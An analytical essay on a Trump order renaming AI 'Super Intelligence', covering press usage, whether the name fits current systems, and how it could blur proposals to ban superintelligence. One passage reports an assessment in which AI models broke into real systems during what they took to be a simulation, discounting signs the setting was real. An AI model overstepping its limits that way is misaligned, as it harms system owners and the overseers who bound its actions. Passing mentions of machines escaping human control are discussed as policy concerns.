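The press has mostly kept using "AI" and reported on the term "Super Intelligence" without adopting it. Inside the Suits notes, for example, that in the *60 Minutes* interview of 8 November the CBS interviewer said "AI" throughout while Trump said "SI". CBS had some reason to avoid annoying him, since its parent company had paid $16 million in 2025 to settle his lawsuit over an earlier edition of the programme.

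On 27 October Trump asked when The Wall Street Journal would switch to the new term, which is the best evidence that it had not yet done so. Fox Business, whose parent company is controlled by the same family as the Journal's, used the term on the evening of the order, in a headline by Compton about executives who "ink separate SI accord". The headline had no quotation marks around "SI", but it also used "AI", and the accord had "Super Intelligence" in its title, so it does not show that Fox Business had switched.

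The Associated Press still used "AI" in the headline of its November story on the technology outages. In January 2025 the agency accepted Trump's change of Denali to "Mount McKinley" because the mountain is entirely inside the United States and the president had the authority to rename it. It kept "Gulf of Mexico" because other countries share that body of water and the agency serves readers around the world. The same reasoning may explain why it kept "AI", which is also used in other countries.

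In a November headline on the talks in Shenzhen, Voice of America referred in its own words to "human control of military SI". The federal government owns the broadcaster, so the September order arguably covers its website, but a statute protects the independence of its journalists. If the editors used the term because they thought they had to, a court might have to decide whether the order can apply to a news story.

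Reporters who do mention the new name don't always spell it as Trump does. Giella describes the order as a switch to "SI or superintelligence", so readers searching for news of the renaming will also find stories about machines smarter than any human.

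## Is the name accurate, and does it blur proposals to limit superintelligence?

Trump and the White House defend "Super Intelligence" as the more accurate name. In the rationale Giella quotes, the White House argues that today's technologies "far exceed what was envisioned" when people first spoke of artificial intelligence, and that they increasingly represent "not merely artificial intelligence" but a new era. Nearly all of the administration's argument is about the strongest systems, but the September order applies the name to everything federal law calls artificial intelligence.

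The historical claim is wrong. In 1955 John McCarthy and his colleagues proposed that machines could simulate every feature of intelligence, including the ability to improve themselves. They were far too optimistic about how long this would take, and no product on sale in 2026 has fully met their ambition.

"Artificial" describes where intelligence comes from and "super" describes how much of it there is, so a machine more intelligent than any living person would still be artificial. The phrase "not merely artificial" wrongly implies that "artificial" is a low level of intelligence that a system can outgrow. The old name is accurate for everything the order covers, and the new one is an improvement only if "super" is accurate too.

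### The strongest systems of late 2026

The best evidence that AI deserves the word "super" comes from mathematics. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's Claude model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed that carries a $1 million prize. *'Superintelligence is arriving'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, calling building an atomic bomb "a homework problem" by comparison.

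Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including scientific creativity. The best mathematicians had failed at this problem for more than 150 years, so it is hard to deny that Claude has some of what Bostrom meant, at least in mathematics. But Claude didn't work alone. Alpöge wrote that he guided it through the proof until it "began to leave me in awe" (quoted in Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*).

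The evaluator METR provides a broader measure. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published on 20 November, METR reported how long a task AI models can complete half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person would need. In March 2025 the answer was about an hour. By November 2026, the best public models had reached 27 hours, or more than three working days, on a new and harder set of tasks. METR estimated that the figure was doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued, models would reach a working month of about 167 hours in less than a year:

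3.6 × log₂(167 / 27) ≈ 9.5 months

That date is a prediction, and the trend could slow down. The measure also doesn't test for superintelligence. METR's tasks are largely about software, the 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers, and a model that reaches it still fails half the tasks of that length. METR also found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation. That comparison is closer to what Bostrom meant, but those people were not necessarily the best in the world, and coding and optimisation are a small part of "practically every field".

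Wang, who thinks superintelligence is arriving soon, also wrote that the remaining obstacles for the models are "no longer intelligence" but "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". Know-how includes, for example, what an engineer has learned from running the same furnace for twenty years and nobody has written down. "Plumbing" presumably means connecting a model to the records and machines it needs, and experiments take time however clever the experimenter is.

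Whether these obstacles count against the name depends on what intelligence includes. Slow experiments and missing connections limit what a system can get done, but they would hold back a genius too. Missing know-how is different, because a machine that knows less about furnaces than the engineer isn't better than the best people in that field. Wang would presumably reply that the model could learn it quickly if given the chance. That may be true, but the model wouldn't qualify as superintelligent until it had.

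Bostrom's definition also requires general wisdom, and current models have a poor record on that. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines cases in which Anthropic's models broke into real systems when they were supposed to be taking part in a simulation. It found that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. A careful human tester who saw the same evidence would probably have stopped to ask whether the systems were real.

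AI companies have commercial reasons to describe their models generously. Yet in September, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Walker, 2026) reported that even OpenAI's president had suggested only that the company's new Astra model might qualify as artificial general intelligence, a lower bar than superintelligence. So in the technical sense, "super" is wrong for every publicly known system as a whole, though it is no longer absurd and may already be accurate in a few fields.

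The name could be defended as a description of where AI is heading. Guy Zidkia, the chief executive of mylo AI, told Giella that the term "acknowledges the direction" of a revolution already under way. But Zidkia also defined superintelligence as surpassing the best human minds across virtually every field and called it the next stage of AI, so by his account the name doesn't accurately describe AI today.

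### Everything else the order covers

The name is plainly inaccurate for ordinary software. Spam filters from the early 2000s and phone autocorrect meet the legal definition of AI, so the order makes them Super Intelligence. The label applies however badly the software works, so it covers even a spam filter that discards half of a user's wanted mail.

The name also doesn't fit most of the software federal agencies use. During the Biden administration, agencies listed more than 700 uses of AI on AI.gov. Nobody thought any of them involved a machine that could outthink the best human minds, but under Trump's order nearly all of them would count as uses of Super Intelligence. Even if the name becomes accurate for the strongest models within a few years, it could still be wrong for most of what it covers.

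Taking "super" to mean better than a person at a particular task would make the name too broad to distinguish AI from other machines. It would fit a spam filter, which sorts a million messages faster than any clerk, but also a pocket calculator or a forklift. It still would not fit some of the software that the order covers, such as software that recognises surnames, which a person can do easily.

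The better defence is that names don't have to be accurate. The term "artificial intelligence" described an aspiration in 1955, when no machine was intelligent in any ordinary sense, and people got used to it. This is a fair argument for tolerating the new name, but anyone who makes it gives up Trump's reason for the change, which was accuracy. On 4 December he was still calling "super" a "much more accurate term".

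### What people want to limit

An inaccurate name does more harm when people need the word for something else, and "superintelligence" was already the subject of a public campaign when Trump renamed AI. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably. Its signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office (2026) quoted the statement's main sentence in a draft bill on data centres that March.

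The statement's introduction contrasts AI tools, which it says may bring great benefits to health and prosperity, with superintelligence, which it says could significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. People could therefore sign the statement and still like chatbots, as many signatories presumably did.

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar put a similar demand into a bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which they unveiled on 23 September 2026, the day after Trump announced the new name at the UN. On 1 December, Sanders told the Senate that AI was a "national emergency" and called for a ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI. He admitted that the experts' fears might be misplaced, but said he would "rather be safe than sorry" (Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*).

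Sanders and Casar's bill would permanently prohibit superintelligence, with up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. Its pause on advanced AI would last only until a new federal agency had rules in place. The proposal therefore needs separate terms for advanced systems, superintelligence, and all other AI.

On 22 November, after the Riemann proof, Wang wrote that superintelligence was arriving and that people "should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". He did not call for a ban, but he criticised the "lazy thinking" of people in his industry who treat superintelligence as inevitable and ask only how to build it safely. When critics pointed out that he was helping to build it, he replied that the path was not inevitable and that leadership mattered. As evidence, he pointed to Meta's decision to delay its Muse model for months and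 to Mark Zuckerberg's call for labs to spend most of their computing power on customers rather than on AI that improves itself.

Wang's post uses both "AI" and "superintelligence". An official summarising it under the September order would have to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and leave "superintelligence" alone. The result would be a warning that superintelligence is arriving and that society should not hand itself over to Super Intelligence, with the two terms meaning different things.

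### One sentence, read in two ways

Suppose a law prohibited "development of superintelligence" without defining the term. In the technical sense, the law would forbid building only one kind of machine, which doesn't yet exist, but with the meaning the order gives "Super Intelligence", it would forbid almost all new work on software that learns.

| Activity | Technical sense | The order's sense |
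|---|---|---|
| Building a machine to outdo the best people in nearly every field | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Training next year's chatbot | Allowed, unless it would be superintelligent | Forbidden |
| Teaching hospital software to find tumours in scans | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Retraining a bank's fraud filter on new cases | Allowed | Probably forbidden |
| Training small models to study how to control larger ones | Allowed | Forbidden |
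| Using a chatbot that a company finished last year | Allowed | Allowed, because the sentence covers only development |
| Growing brain tissue that outthinks everyone | Forbidden | Probably allowed, because tissue is not a "machine-based system" |

The last row shows that the order's definition is much broader than the technical one but doesn't cover everything the technical one does. A computer that has come to choose its own goals is a more worrying case than brain tissue. A court would probably find that it still had "human-defined objectives", since people set its original ones. But a ban that used the order's definition could be less certain to cover this computer than any other, even though it is the kind the ban's supporters fear most.

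A ban that covers only superintelligence in the technical sense might take effect too late, because a company can't always know before training a model how capable it will be. Sanders and Casar's bill deals with this by also banning systems that show any of six "precursor" traits. Del Schlangen argues in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) that this would reach existing models. One trait is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and the sponsors said in their own press release that today's models can automate such research.

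Schlangen also cites METR's estimate of 5 November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because of AI used in the research. Whether doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating is debatable, but Schlangen points out that "automate" has no such qualifier. This seems right on the wording he quotes, though the sponsors may well want to cover today's strongest models. If so, the bill covers more than its title suggests, since a reader who knew the technical meaning would expect a ban only on future machines.

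### What a shared name could do to the debate

Critics mainly complain that the new name removes a useful distinction between superintelligence and ordinary AI. Tech Times UK made this complaint in a headline, and Jason Blazakis developed it in *Trump’s Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to ‘Super Intelligence’* (Talking Points Memo, 2026). Blazakis explains that optimists expect superintelligence to bring abundance, while others expect it to cause human extinction. Neither expectation makes much sense for an AI tool such as a fraud filter.

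There is already evidence that the terms get mixed up. On 23 September the Associated Press printed an interview in which Sanders asked whether "we really want to develop a super intelligence" that could act independently of human control (Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). He meant the technical sense, but the term appeared in Trump's two-word spelling on the same day that Michael Kratsios used it at the UN for AI in general. Only capitalization distinguished the two uses, and that distinction is lost in speech, including at Senate hearings.

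The White House doesn't always capitalize the term either. Its page *Lead the World in SI* credits Trump with "accelerating innovation in super intelligence" and launching "a national SI strategy". The page is about AI in general, along with digital assets and advanced manufacturing, but a reader who knew only the technical sense of the term would conclude that the government was racing to build the superintelligence that Sanders wants to ban.

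On the day of Wang's warning, Elon Musk wrote that a SpaceX landing had not used AI, "but we will be using a lot of SI" in the future. Giella explained "SI" in brackets as "superintelligence". Musk had used "SI" as a synonym for AI in October, but here he contrasted the two, so Giella's reading may be right. It is hard to tell whether Musk meant better autopilot software or a machine smarter than humans.

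These examples show that readers can misunderstand the words, but not that the name changed a legislator's vote or a bill.

The confusion also predates Trump's renaming. Siegler describes how the industry drifted from "AGI" towards "superintelligence" as "AGI" became the subject of contracts and lawsuits. In an August 2026 essay, Zuckerberg wrote of "delivering superintelligence to everyone". Three months later, the head of his superintelligence lab warned that people might lose control of it. Sanders and Casar also stretch the term by including systems that only "match" human performance, which most researchers would call AGI. Cappelletti's report leaves out "match" and describes their bill's target as a system that exceeds human ability.

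Trump's change is still larger than any of these. The companies and the bill's sponsors changed how capable very strong AI must be to count as superintelligence, while the order gives nearly the same name to AI above and below that threshold.

Critics also worry about inflated claims. A seller can now call an ordinary product Super Intelligence and point out that the US government uses the same term. Salesforce already uses the name in a product, which is evidence that companies will use it to sell things. It is less certain that customers will be misled about how smart a product is, since a business that tries it for a week will probably find out.

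The most serious charge is that the name will make powerful systems harder to regulate. An opponent of the Sanders bill could tell voters that it would ban "SI" and correctly add that, under the order, SI includes the software that protects their bank accounts. But the confusion could also help the bill's supporters, who can quote the White House saying it is accelerating super intelligence. It is hard to predict which effect would be larger. If the bill fails, the name will be a poor explanation, because the bill faced long odds, according to Cappelletti, in a Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules.

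### The replies

Defenders of the name can reply that context settles the meaning. This is largely true for legislation, because drafters define the terms that matter. S. 2938, a 2025 Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, defines 15 terms, according to the bill-summary site Congress Docket. It defines an "advanced artificial intelligence system" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it defines "artificial superintelligence" separately, by abilities such as long-term autonomous operation. If the bill became law, a court applying it would have no reason to look at Trump's order.

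Another reply is that the order left the legal definition of AI unchanged, so existing rules cover exactly what they covered before. That is also true, and it means that the charge of harder regulation can't yet rest on any change in the law. (A new statutory definition from Kratsios could alter this.)

Both replies are weaker outside a statute. The *Statement on Superintelligence* has a short introduction that makes its meaning clear, but headlines and placards usually don't. Similarly, if a 2027 survey asks about banning "super intelligence" without explaining the term, nobody will know which technology respondents had in mind, and comparisons with earlier surveys will be unreliable. A sentence of explanation in the question would fix this.

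Legislators can also use other terms. In November Casar posted "Ban RSI", meaning recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI that then does the same. He has proposed a "skinny bill" on that alone. The term describes an activity, so it avoids the argument over how intelligent a machine must be to count as "super", though its abbreviation unfortunately still ends in "SI". Schlangen notes, however, that the existing bill uses the phrase once and never defines it.

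The most hopeful reply is that the new name may draw attention to powerful systems. Someone who hears officials say "Super Intelligence" every day might start to ask whether a machine smarter than people is coming and who would control it. There is little evidence for this prediction so far. Wang's post drew more than 8 million views in half a day, but he was reacting to a famous proof and used the ordinary technical term, so the renaming probably had little to do with it.

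The Super Intelligence Force's findings will be an early test of whether the name blurs proposals to limit superintelligence. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*, an opinion piece by Eric Hal Schwartz, says that the group has 120 days to examine the risks and opportunities of advancing AI and how the government should respond. That period ends on 1 February 2027, counted from Trump's announcement. Schwartz thinks that Washington is passing off a change of terminology as a strategy. If the findings treat machines that could escape human control as a separate problem, the name will have done less damage than the critics fear. To do that, the group would need a separate word for those machines, which the order doesn't provide.
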